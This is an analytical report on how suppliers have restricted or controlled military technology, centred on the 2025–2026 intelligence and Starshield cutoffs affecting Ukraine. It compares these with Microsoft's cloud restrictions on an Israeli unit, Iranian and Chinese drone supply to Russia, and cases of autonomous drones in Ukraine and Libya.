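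### The pause of March 2025

On 28 February 2025 Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office. Washington suspended weapons deliveries on 3 March, and two days later the CIA's director confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence. On 7 March the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which buys commercial satellite images for the American government, suspended Ukraine's accounts on the portal where it shares them. Many of those images came from the US firm Maxar, whose satellites were still working normally. The government could cut off Ukraine's access because Ukraine was getting the images through an American government programme.

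During the pause, Ukraine had less warning of incoming strikes and was less able to find targets far behind the front. Russian forces also retook Sudzha, the main town Ukraine held in the Kursk region. The pause may have helped them, but they had been closing in on the supply road to Sudzha for weeks, so the timing is weak evidence that it did.

Ukraine turned to its other partners, and France said it was still sharing its own intelligence. On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington agreed the same day to resume intelligence sharing and weapons deliveries. The short pause became a precedent. When American officials threatened another in 2026, Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) pointed out that Washington had already shown it could do this.

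### The threats over Russian refineries

The 2026 dispute was about Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries, which Trump blamed for high energy prices that were hurting his party before the November midterm elections. A Reuters report in The Straits Times adds that experts attributed the price rise mainly to the war with Iran. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner told Ukrainian officials that Washington had repeatedly asked them to stop the strikes and was frustrated that they had not.

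On 11 October Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine, which surprised both countries. American officials then called senior Ukrainians, including the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi. One Ukrainian official told Rushton that the callers threatened to end both intelligence sharing and PURL, a scheme through which mainly NATO members buy American weapons for Ukraine. PURL had provided weapons worth $6.7 billion in its first year. The threats are fairly well established, because Pavlo Palisa, the deputy head of Zelensky's office, confirmed them on the record to the Financial Times.

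It is less clear whether Washington carried out any part of its threat to withhold intelligence. Zelensky said that no Western partner had warned Ukraine before a missile strike on 13 October, while Trump said the United States was still sharing intelligence (Ruberry, 2026, *US is still sharing intel with Kyiv, Trump says*). These statements could both be true if Washington withheld only launch warnings or if its sensors missed that strike.

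### The speed cap

Early on 14 October, Ukrainian drone crews began losing their satellite links. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelensky on defence technology, said the armed forces had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). A speed cap cut off any terminal moving faster than a set limit, so crews had to fly slowly or lose the link.

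Accounts of that speed limit differ. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* reports that it began at 60 km/h and rose to 161 km/h the same evening. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that it began at 160 km/h and dropped the next day. UNITED24 Media plausibly attributes some of the confusion to a delay. Terminals kept working for two or three minutes after passing the limit, so a crew would notice the lost connection at whatever speed its drone had reached by then.

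| When | Speed at which links failed | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 October | No failures up to about 470 km/h | Ukrainian operators, in UNITED24 Media |
| 14 October, 1:43 a.m. | 60 km/h | Ukrainian operators, in UNITED24 Media |
| 14 October | 110–120 km/h, for 10–20 seconds at a time | Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps |
| 14 October, 8:13 p.m. | 161 km/h | Ukrainian operators, in UNITED24 Media |
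| 15 October | 60–80 km/h | Meduza |
| 15 October | 160 km/h | A source in Ukraine's defence ministry |
| 24 October | Earlier speeds restored | Zelensky |
| From about 9 November | 161 km/h, over occupied territory | Zelensky |

A drone flying at 110 to 120 km/h travels 300 to 670 metres during a 10- to 20-second dropout, while its pilot cannot steer it or see where it is going. The 7th Corps cancelled some missions for this reason.

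The cap mainly hurt "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply lines and depots 50 to 300 kilometres away, and fast interceptors. An ordinary Shahed flies at roughly 180 km/h and a jet-powered one much faster, so an interceptor limited to speeds below 160 km/h cannot catch either from behind. Small first-person-view drones were unaffected because they do not use satellites, and terminals at fixed positions kept working, according to NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026). An officer of the Azov brigade described a slight but not critical loss of tempo.

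Slow flight also makes a strike drone easier to shoot down. A 200-kilometre flight takes 75 minutes at 160 km/h and about 38 minutes at 320 km/h. If half of the drones survive the faster flight and the risk per minute is the same at both speeds, about a quarter survive the slower one.

The government-backed UNITED24 Media reports that successful strikes fell significantly on the first day, but gives no count. The cap clearly did harm, but the front did not collapse. Russian forces made only very small gains in November, when a cap was again in place.

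Ukrainian officials spent 14 and 15 October calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. European governments, which had paid for many of the subscriptions, also helped. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly asked Musk whether he was again using his products for political purposes, and added, "As your European customers, we are watching you."

### Musk's two explanations

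On 15 October Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides any limits. Three officials told Reuters that the order came from the White House and reached the Pentagon's leaders as a message that the service needed to be slowed. A senior American official said the president had made no such request. The White House did not answer when Reuters asked whether anyone else there had.

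Musk gave a second explanation on 24 October, the day full speed returned. He wrote that Ukraine had broken the terms of Starlink, the civilian service, by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We simply enforced our terms." Ukrainian officials denied breaking the terms.

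The two explanations do not contradict each other, because they concern different services. But the second cannot account for a cap on Starshield, which is not a civilian service. It also fits the written terms poorly. Musk said that Starlink was for "civilian or defensive use", but *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes terms under which the service is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". That wording covers an interceptor protecting a power station as much as a drone attacking a fuel depot. And if SpaceX closed the loophole by capping speed, lifting the cap reopened it, unless SpaceX had found another method by then, such as blocking particular accounts.

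No source establishes that the refinery dispute caused the cap. The cap came three days after Trump's ceasefire announcement, and Beskrestnov said the timing could not be a coincidence. The officials who traced the order to the White House did not say who gave it. The cap also could not have protected refineries directly, because Starlink does not work inside Russia and the drones that hit refineries use other links. As a response to the dispute, it would make sense only as a punishment or a warning.

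Four Republican and five Democratic senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether any official had ordered or approved the restrictions. The inspector general's office declined on 27 October, saying the department was better placed to handle the matter. It called the dispute contractual, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

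### The cap returns in November

The restored service lasted about two weeks. In mid-November, Zelensky said that for five days Starshield terminals over occupied territory had been losing their links when moving faster than 161 km/h, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Zelenskiy escalates criticism of SpaceX over speed caps* (2026). Ukraine had asked SpaceX about this and was told it was "some kind of technical issue". SpaceX denied making any change and told Axios that the reports were false.

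The speed limit could be a fault, since SpaceX has adjusted its Ukrainian service before, for example to shut out Russian terminals in February. But 161 km/h is 100 miles an hour, which looks like a chosen figure, and the limit was the same in October. The area affected also suggests a deliberate choice. Zelensky at first described restrictions along the whole front line as well as in occupied areas. By 27 November, a senior member of the Ukrainian military had told Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, that they existed only over land Russia holds, which he called a political decision. Someone probably had to draw that boundary, but his account does not identify who.

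Ravid (2026) notes in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that the new cap began around the time Witkoff and Kushner met Putin. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because diplomatic meetings were so frequent that autumn that almost any disruption would have fallen close to one.

Another soldier told Myronyshena that some missions suffered extremely high drone losses and that the military had cancelled others. He said the affected drones included the FP-2, a strike drone that carries up to 200 kilograms. Zelensky objected to the losses and also argued that if America restricts the service only over occupied land, it is already partly treating that land as no longer Ukrainian.

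According to Zelensky, the cap was still hampering interceptors in early December. Musk still maintained that he had restricted only Starlink. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* on 2 December that NATO could not tell who was responsible either. If Ukraine's dates are right, one cap or the other had been in force for about two thirds of the previous seven weeks.

### Whether the pressure changed what Ukraine did

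The March 2025 pause is the best evidence that pressure works. Ukraine accepted the ceasefire proposal within a week and signed a minerals agreement with Washington at the end of April. But the United States had also suspended weapons deliveries, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from the loss of intelligence. Accepting the proposal also committed Ukraine to little, because the ceasefire required Russia's agreement and Russia did not give it.

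The results in 2026 are poorer. Zelensky signalled that Ukraine would respect the energy truce, though he wanted to know its terms. He did this before the cap, so any credit belongs to the threats or to the hope of a real truce. Russia had hit a power station in Kharkiv within hours of Trump's announcement, which gave Ukraine little reason to hold back for long. By 12 November Ukraine's General Staff was showing footage of a strike on the Russian port of Ust-Luga, according to a headline in UNN's *Ukraine again records Starshield speed restrictions* (2026). Ust-Luga exports a great deal of oil, but it is a port rather than a refinery, and one strike is weak evidence about a whole campaign. A weekly count of refinery strikes before and after 11 October would be much better evidence.

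The pressure may even have made the refinery strikes more effective. *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026) quotes a social media post claiming that the dispute pushed Ukraine to adopt an Israeli satellite link for those strikes, which might let crews change a drone's target in flight. A social media post is weak evidence, but switching to another link would be a natural response. The cap hurt the drones that depended on SpaceX but did not affect the ones Washington was complaining about.

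### The power of a firm and of a state

In 2022 Musk could refuse a request from Ukraine without asking anyone, because SpaceX owned Starlink and no government had told the company what to do near Crimea. By his own account, though, he would have obeyed an order from the US president, so he could make that decision only while Washington chose not to intervene.

Maxar had no comparable choice in 2025, because the American government was the customer and could decide who else saw the images it had bought. Ukraine could look for other satellite firms or another government willing to share, but it could not appeal to Maxar.

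Starshield was supposed to move control from Musk to the government, and in 2026 it may have done so, but the result was in some ways worse for Ukraine. SpaceX could hold Washington responsible, while Washington could say that the president had not asked for anything. According to the Associated Press, Vice President JD Vance hinted that Musk and the White House were coordinating, which would make it hard to separate their roles even in principle. Kyiv therefore did not know whom to persuade or what would end the restriction. If the cap was meant as leverage, this was a serious weakness, because Ukraine could not negotiate over a condition that the other side said did not exist.

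### The case for owning data, links and models

The argument of Ukrainians and Europeans who want independence holds whether or not the White House ordered the cap, because somebody could impose it overnight, without notice, and a month and a half later neither Ukraine nor its allies could establish who had. An army cannot plan an operation around a system with that weakness. *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield* (Cook, 2026) reports that Mette Frederiksen, Denmark's prime minister, said the United States knew that Ukraine and other European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without these satellites.

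As her remark suggests, the strongest part of the case is that the October cap also stopped interceptors from catching drones on their way to Ukrainian cities. A supplier may have good reasons to limit attacks on certain targets, as supporters of supplier-set limits argue, but the risk of escalation doesn't justify limiting how many incoming drones a country can shoot down.

Ukraine faced the cap even though it had kept many of its promises about American weapons and its allies had paid the bills promptly. The dispute that preceded the cap was about fuel prices and an American election, and Ukraine could not have resolved either issue by using Starshield more carefully.

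A partner needs to own different things at each layer. Ukraine already holds most of its combat footage and gets a copy of any model that a foreign firm trains at Avengers Labs. If it also had the training code, its engineers could keep improving a drone's software after a dispute with the maker. Intelligence is harder to replace, because Ukraine has few satellites of its own. Links are the weakest layer, and losing them makes even good software less useful. An interceptor's software may recognise a Shahed, but the crew first needs a link to fly the drone close enough to see one.

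In *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, Tucker and Lawrence (2026) describe several militaries looking for alternatives to Starlink. The Finnish satellite firm Iceye announced that it would explore "sovereign satellite communications" with Nokia and Ukraine's defence ministry. Some Ukrainian units have turned to drones with their own radio links, such as the HX-2.

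### Cost, time and the loss of restraint

Independence from Starlink would be expensive. Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, and Ukraine uses tens of thousands of its terminals. Canada's contract for Lightspeed, a network that the Canadian firm Telesat is building, is worth CA$2.3 billion, according to *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). That is very roughly a quarter of what PURL provided in its first year. A group of European countries could afford a contract of that size, but Ukraine could hardly do so alone without buying far fewer drones and shells.

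Ukraine cannot buy a replacement for SpaceX's satellite service this winter, and Cook writes that it has no real alternative at present. The EU is planning its own network of about 290 satellites, IRIS², but when it signed the contract in December 2024, it expected full service around 2030. In the meantime Ukraine needs SpaceX, and a public campaign to get rid of the company could worsen relations with it.

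New networks may not be fully independent either. The French company Eutelsat, which owns the rival OneWeb network, planned to launch 32 satellites on a SpaceX rocket on 30 November, according to a headline in SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026). An Israeli link would give Israel's government some control over the service. For most partners, the realistic goal is several suppliers that are unlikely to cut them off at the same time. Two unrelated links that each fail one month in ten will fail together only one month in a hundred. If the same government can stop both, the second link adds far less protection.

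The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can restrain a partner whose access cannot be cut off. Suppose an army starts using a supplied targeting system against civilians. Courts are slow, and the supplier can do little more than complain about a broken end-use assurance, but it can close the army's account the same day. People who want legal limits on transfers should hesitate before giving up that power, especially since they cannot assume that every future partner will behave as well as Ukraine.

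In these three episodes, however, there is no evidence that anyone cut Ukraine off to protect civilians. Musk feared escalation in 2022, Washington wanted concessions in 2025, and the reason in 2026 is in dispute. Each time a supplier cuts off a system for such purposes, it gives the partner another reason to find a replacement and so weakens its own leverage. If Washington one day needs to stop a partner from committing a serious crime, the partner may have stopped relying on the system years earlier because of a dispute over diesel.

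A supplier could keep some power to restrict a system and still be more reliable by promising in the contract to give notice, put its reasons in writing and never restrict air defence. European governments are well placed to ask for such terms because they pay for many of the subscriptions. A contract would not stop a determined president, but it would make it harder to pass off a deliberate restriction as a technical issue.

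Restricting a satellite link can also weaken human control over the drones that use it. With a working link, an operator can look at a truck 150 kilometres away and decide not to hit it. Without one, the crew can either keep the drone at home or rely on its software to select targets. A supplier that cuts the link to encourage restraint therefore gives the partner a strong reason to build drones that can strike without an operator's approval.

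## How transfers worked in other wars

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled part of its service to the Israeli military because a unit was apparently using it for mass surveillance of civilians. None of Ukraine's suppliers restricted a system for a similar reason. Other recent wars also involved richer recipients, less cautious suppliers and parts from third countries, so they help show which lessons from Ukraine apply elsewhere.

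### American cloud and AI services in Israel

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The war that followed strained the Israeli military's own servers, and the military relied more on outside firms. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) examined internal company data for the Associated Press investigation *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the attack. By that July, the data it stored with Microsoft had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes.

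The 200-fold rise is hard to interpret without a starting level, since going from 10 translated messages a week to 2,000 would be the same increase. How the military used the services is more informative. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, transcribes and translates intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. Analysts can then search the text, for example for two people giving each other directions, and cross-check what they find with the army's own targeting systems to find a location.

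Israel built those targeting systems itself. According to Vision of Humanity, which draws on reporting by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, the Gospel proposes buildings to strike and Lavender proposes people. Lavender at one point listed 37,000 potential targets, and an operator said he spent about 20 seconds on each. No one has publicly traced any name on that list to text that Azure translated.

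The sales and the growth in use are well documented, but the claim that American services contributed to particular deaths is not. The nearest evidence comes from an intelligence officer who told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew, but did not say whose software made the errors. The army says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that AI helps it find more targets without losing accuracy.

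### Microsoft's decision to disable services

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*). On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft ordered a second review because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

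On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he said the review supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. The reviewers looked at Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages, but did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

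The decision came 50 days after the article. Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit involved, appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, an extract from The Guardian's later reporting. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

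Microsoft's terms were also narrower than the public argument about Gaza. They require AI customers to keep human oversight and access controls, according to the company's June 2026 *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Microsoft acted on a breach involving surveillance. It still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation, so Israeli units can presumably still use its tools to translate intercepts and then compare the results with a target list.

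As an end-use control, the terms let Microsoft act on a breach but gave it little ability to discover one. Billing records can show that a customer stores a huge amount of data and buys a lot of transcription, which is a reason to ask questions, but not whose calls it is transcribing. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources "had information we could not access". In a July shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) cites this admission to argue that the company's human rights checks had failed.

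That criticism is fair, but inspecting customers' files would have a serious drawback. Ukraine, for instance, might not have trusted Microsoft with government data if the company had routinely read what its customers stored. A supplier that cannot see the files also knows less about what its customer does, which may reduce its responsibility for the customer's actions.

*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) lists the changes Microsoft announced on 4 June, including stricter reviews before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The clearance change could matter most, since an employee with an Israeli clearance may see misuse but not be free to report it to Microsoft. None of the changes lets the company inspect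 a customer's content.

The restriction may also have had a side effect. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the restriction was complicating the American prosecution of a Gazan man accused of joining the Hamas attack. He had asked the court to stop the authentication of six recordings.

Google and Amazon serve the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. In October 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that the contract bars both firms from restricting Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaches their usual terms. Both firms rejected the suggestion that they were evading legal obligations. If the report is right, a large enough customer can negotiate away terms like Microsoft's, which let the supplier cut it off.

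### Iranian drones and Chinese parts for Russia

Iran first sold Russia finished Shahed drones in 2022 and then helped it build them at a factory in Alabuga, in the Russian region of Tatarstan. Iran admits only that it sent a small number before the invasion of Ukraine. Contract documents that hackers published in 2024 suggest a price of about $193,000 per drone for an order of 6,000. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN that about 90 percent of the production stages now took place in Russia and that a drone cost roughly $70,000.

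Iran had a good deal of leverage over Russia in 2022, when Russia needed its drones and engineers, but much less once Russia could make and redesign the drones itself. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, Russia condemned the attacks but did not come to Iran's defence. Russia may have had other reasons to stay out, but by then it no longer depended on Iran for drones. This supports the expectation, drawn from the war in Ukraine, that joint production makes a capability hard to withdraw.

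No public evidence suggests that Iran limited what Russia could attack. The main legal limit came from the UN Security Council, whose restrictions on Iranian missile and drone exports ran until October 2023. Western governments said Iran's sales to Russia violated these restrictions, which both countries denied.

Chinese firms have more influence over Russian production because it needs a constant supply of engines and electronics. Beijing says it gives neither side lethal weapons and strictly controls exports of drones and parts with military uses. In October 2024, however, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies that it accused of helping make a complete Russian attack drone, the Garpiya. China could probably slow Russia's drone production within months, but it has shown little sign of wanting to.

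The evidence on Chinese satellite images is weaker. In January 2023 the United States sanctioned Spacety, a private Chinese company, saying it had provided radar images of Ukraine to support the Wagner mercenary group. In October 2025 a Ukrainian intelligence official said that China itself was passing Russia satellite intelligence for missile strikes. The Kremlin said Russia had its own capabilities. Ukraine has an interest in making the claim and did not publish the images, so outsiders cannot tell whether China picked targets, sold ordinary pictures or did neither.

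The Geran-5, a jet-powered attack drone, combines many of these sources. Ukrainian military intelligence found it strongly similar to Iran's Karrar drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia unleashes its Geran-5 air defense killer on Ukraine*. Its engine comes from the Chinese firm Telefly, and its tracker uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap British-designed hobbyist computer. Iran could no longer ground this drone by withdrawing its help, but a shortage of Telefly engines would stop production until Russia found a replacement.

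### The strike on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones on 2 December, almost all at Kyiv and in daylight. The Ukrainian air force said most appeared to be Geran-5s. Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, reports that the attack also injured 59 people and damaged the National Opera, the German embassy and nearly 40 residential buildings. He does not mention autonomous guidance.

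That claim comes from Kryzhanivska (2026), who writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that the drones used an autonomous guidance system. She relies on *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, research that AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) published shortly before the strike. It describes a Russian module called Susanin, which navigates by terrain images and fits on the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the smaller Molniya. This is strong background evidence that a Geran-5 can navigate without satellites, but it cannot show how the drones over Kyiv navigated that day.

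According to the AIN study, boards like those in Susanin can already handle terminal guidance, but detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer. Zelensky's adviser Serhii Beskrestnov described drones that come closer to choosing targets independently. He said that after jamming, a drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, while one running another program simply strikes anywhere. His remarks are reported in vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

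The impact sites do not show whether the drones chose their own targets. Ukrainian forces shot many of them down, and debris started some of the fires. A drone that hit a car park beside the opera house might have selected it as a target, missed a preset coordinate nearby, or fallen there after an interception. To tell which, investigators would need the mission file and the software from a fairly intact wreck.

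Nobody has published the names of the people who wrote the Geran-5's program, but the AIN study identifies Russians who have worked on related technology. Alexei Florov, a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros, told the defence ministry in 2023 about talks with Stanislav Ashmanov's team on guidance for small drones. Dmitry Gavrilov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology later appeared on patents for recognising military equipment and guiding aircraft. Their work shows that Russia has its own developers in this field but does not connect either man to the strike.

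The analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range. He counts 60 to 65 jet drones used against the city in 48 hours. He argues that daylight helps calibrate the cameras and that residents' videos show where the drones hit. The timing also fits a simpler motive, to frighten people, since more of them are on the streets during the day.

An earlier strike provides better evidence of a Russian drone choosing its own target. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion article, says that a drone with no link to its operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an American-designed Nvidia computer in the wreckage and could read the object-recognition code because it was unencrypted. Code like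 this can show what a drone was looking for, but the claim that no operator intervened also depends on evidence about the radio link. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees such strikes. TechRadar's *Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin platform* noted that only Ukraine had confirmed the AI in an earlier Russian drone, the V2U.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo the Security Council imposed in 2011, is the source of the common belief that the first drone to attack people by itself did so in Libya in 2020. At the time, Turkey was supporting the UN-recognised government in Tripoli against the commander Khalifa Haftar, whom the United Arab Emirates and Russia backed. The experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as" the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted down Haftar's retreating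 convoys. They said the autonomous weapons had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning that they needed no link to an operator.

The Panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that explodes on its target, was in Libya, including photographs of wreckage. It treated the delivery as a breach of the embargo. It did not document a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a person without an operator, or say that one had killed anybody. Its key sentence also covered ordinary armed drones and other loitering munitions, which may have done all the damage.

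STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, had advertised the drone's autonomous features, but its chief executive said in June 2021 that the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pressed the button. He had an obvious interest in saying so. The Panel published no flight logs or software. The Kargu-2 may have attacked on its own in Libya, but the public evidence is weaker than for the 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia, where investigators had readable code.

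The same Panel called the embargo "totally ineffective" because the states breaking it controlled their own supply routes. Turkey argued that it was helping a recognised government at that government's request. On the other side, the Emirates had Chinese-made armed drones flying for Haftar. The embargo was binding, but no supplier was willing to stop, which suggests that a treaty alone may not limit transfers.

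### Azerbaijan's war in 2020

Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to defeat Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Turkey had sold it the Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone that fires small guided missiles. Israeli firms had sold it loitering munitions, including the Harop, which can home in on a radar by itself or let an operator choose a target by camera. A person probably picked the target in most of the published strikes, so the war is better evidence about arms transfers than about autonomy.

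The best evidence on end-use promises from Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia concerns Canada. Many Turkish-made TB2 drones carried a Canadian camera turret that finds a target and marks it with a laser. Turkey had promised to respect limits on where the turrets went, but in the autumn of 2020 videos and wreckage suggested that Azerbaijan was using them, and the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares drew attention to the exports. Canada suspended the export permits in October and cancelled them in April 2021, after concluding that the use broke Turkey's assurances.

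Canada could stop only future deliveries, and the war had ended five months earlier. Turkey switched to a camera from its own firm Aselsan and kept selling TB2s, including to Ukraine. In January 2024, after Turkey approved Sweden's entry to NATO, Canada made such exports possible again. The control began as a response to a broken promise but became part of an unrelated bargain, much as American limits on Ukraine did.

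Israel acted before the war in one case. In 2017 it suspended Aeronautics' licence to export an attack drone after a complaint that the firm's staff had been asked to demonstrate the weapon on an Armenian position during a visit to Azerbaijan. The company denied wrongdoing, and Israel restored the licence in 2019. Israel does not normally publish its licence conditions, so outsiders cannot tell what Azerbaijan had promised about using the drones after delivery.

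The war did not spread to Turkey or Israel, although Armenia was Russia's treaty ally. It came close to widening on its last full day, when Azerbaijani forces shot down a Russian helicopter over Armenia and killed two of its crew. Azerbaijan apologised at once, and a Russian-brokered ceasefire began hours later. As in Ukraine, leaders were able to contain the incident, but one short war is too little evidence to judge how often they will do so.

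### Ukraine as a supplier

When Iran launched Shahed drones at Gulf states during its 2026 war with the United States, those states needed a cheap defence, and Ukraine had more experience of shooting down Shaheds than anyone. Ukraine sent specialists to the region in March. Zelensky made clear he hoped for something in return, particularly scarce Patriot missiles. Ukraine's ten-year agreements with Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are likely to outlast the emergency.

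Ukraine can sell training and software updates as well as interceptor drones. Crews need to know where to wait, how to read a radar track and what to do when a Shahed changes height, and they need new software when Iran changes the Shahed's design. This gives Ukraine some leverage for as long as the threat keeps changing. But its Gulf customers are rich and can also buy American interceptors such as Merops, so Ukraine would lose sales if it used that leverage as harshly as the United States has used its own.

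Ukraine has not published the conditions attached to its exports. For an interceptor, leaked technology is a bigger worry than attacks on the wrong target. If one interceptor reached Moscow with its software readable, Russian engineers could use it to disguise the drones Russia launches at Kyiv. Western governments have sanctioned many companies in the Emirates for sending goods to Russia.

People can also spread a capability. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and mention reports that people linked to cartels later joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. The rise came before those reports, so Ukrainian training is unlikely to explain it. Kempkey and colleagues judge that such groups have so far gained human skill from wars, not knowledge of AI. A Gulf officer who trains with Ukrainian crews would gain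 the same kind of skill, and revoking an export licence would not take it away.

### Leverage and discovery compared

The table compares the cases on the points that matter most for controlling a transfer. The entries on conditions cover only what is public.

| Supplier and recipient | Supplier's leverage | Recipient's alternatives | Conditions | How outsiders learned of use or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
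| Microsoft, Israel | High, through accounts | Other clouds, own servers | Terms of service | Journalists' sources |
| Iran, Russia | High at first, then low | Russian factories | None known | Wreckage, leaked contracts |
| China, Russia | High for parts | Few at a similar price | Official ban on military use | Wreckage, intelligence claims |
| Turkey, Libya | High | Few | UN embargo barred the supply | UN experts |
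| Turkey and Israel, Azerbaijan | Moderate | Each other's drones | Canadian limits on cameras | Strike videos, wreckage |
| Ukraine, Gulf states | Moderate, through expertise | American interceptors | None published | No known case of misuse |

How much leverage a supplier has depends heavily on what the recipient can buy elsewhere. Microsoft, like SpaceX, could disable an account at once, but Unit 8200 apparently had another cloud provider in mind. Ukraine had no comparable replacement for Starshield, which is why a speed cap hurt it so much. A hosted service therefore gives its owner the most power over recipients with few alternatives. A supplier acting alone may be able to stop a poor country from misusing a system, but a rich country can switch to another firm.

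Suppliers could deal with this by agreeing on common terms. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all refused to store mass surveillance recordings, Unit 8200 would have had to buy and run its own servers, which would have taken months. Such an agreement would be hard to reach while a large customer can ask for a contract without those terms. It would also make it harder for a country under attack to get around a bad decision by the suppliers.

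In the cases where someone exposed a likely breach, the first public evidence came from outside the supplier's checks. Journalists found the surveillance recordings, UN experts documented the drones in Libya, and battlefield videos showed the Canadian cameras. The Aeronautics case, where a complaint reached the Israeli authorities, is a partial exception. This sample is biased, because a supplier that discovers a breach early may fix it quietly. Even so, suppliers would learn more by protecting employees who report misuse and funding people who examine wreckage. Publishing the conditions they set would also help, because an outsider who sees a strike could then tell whether it broke one.
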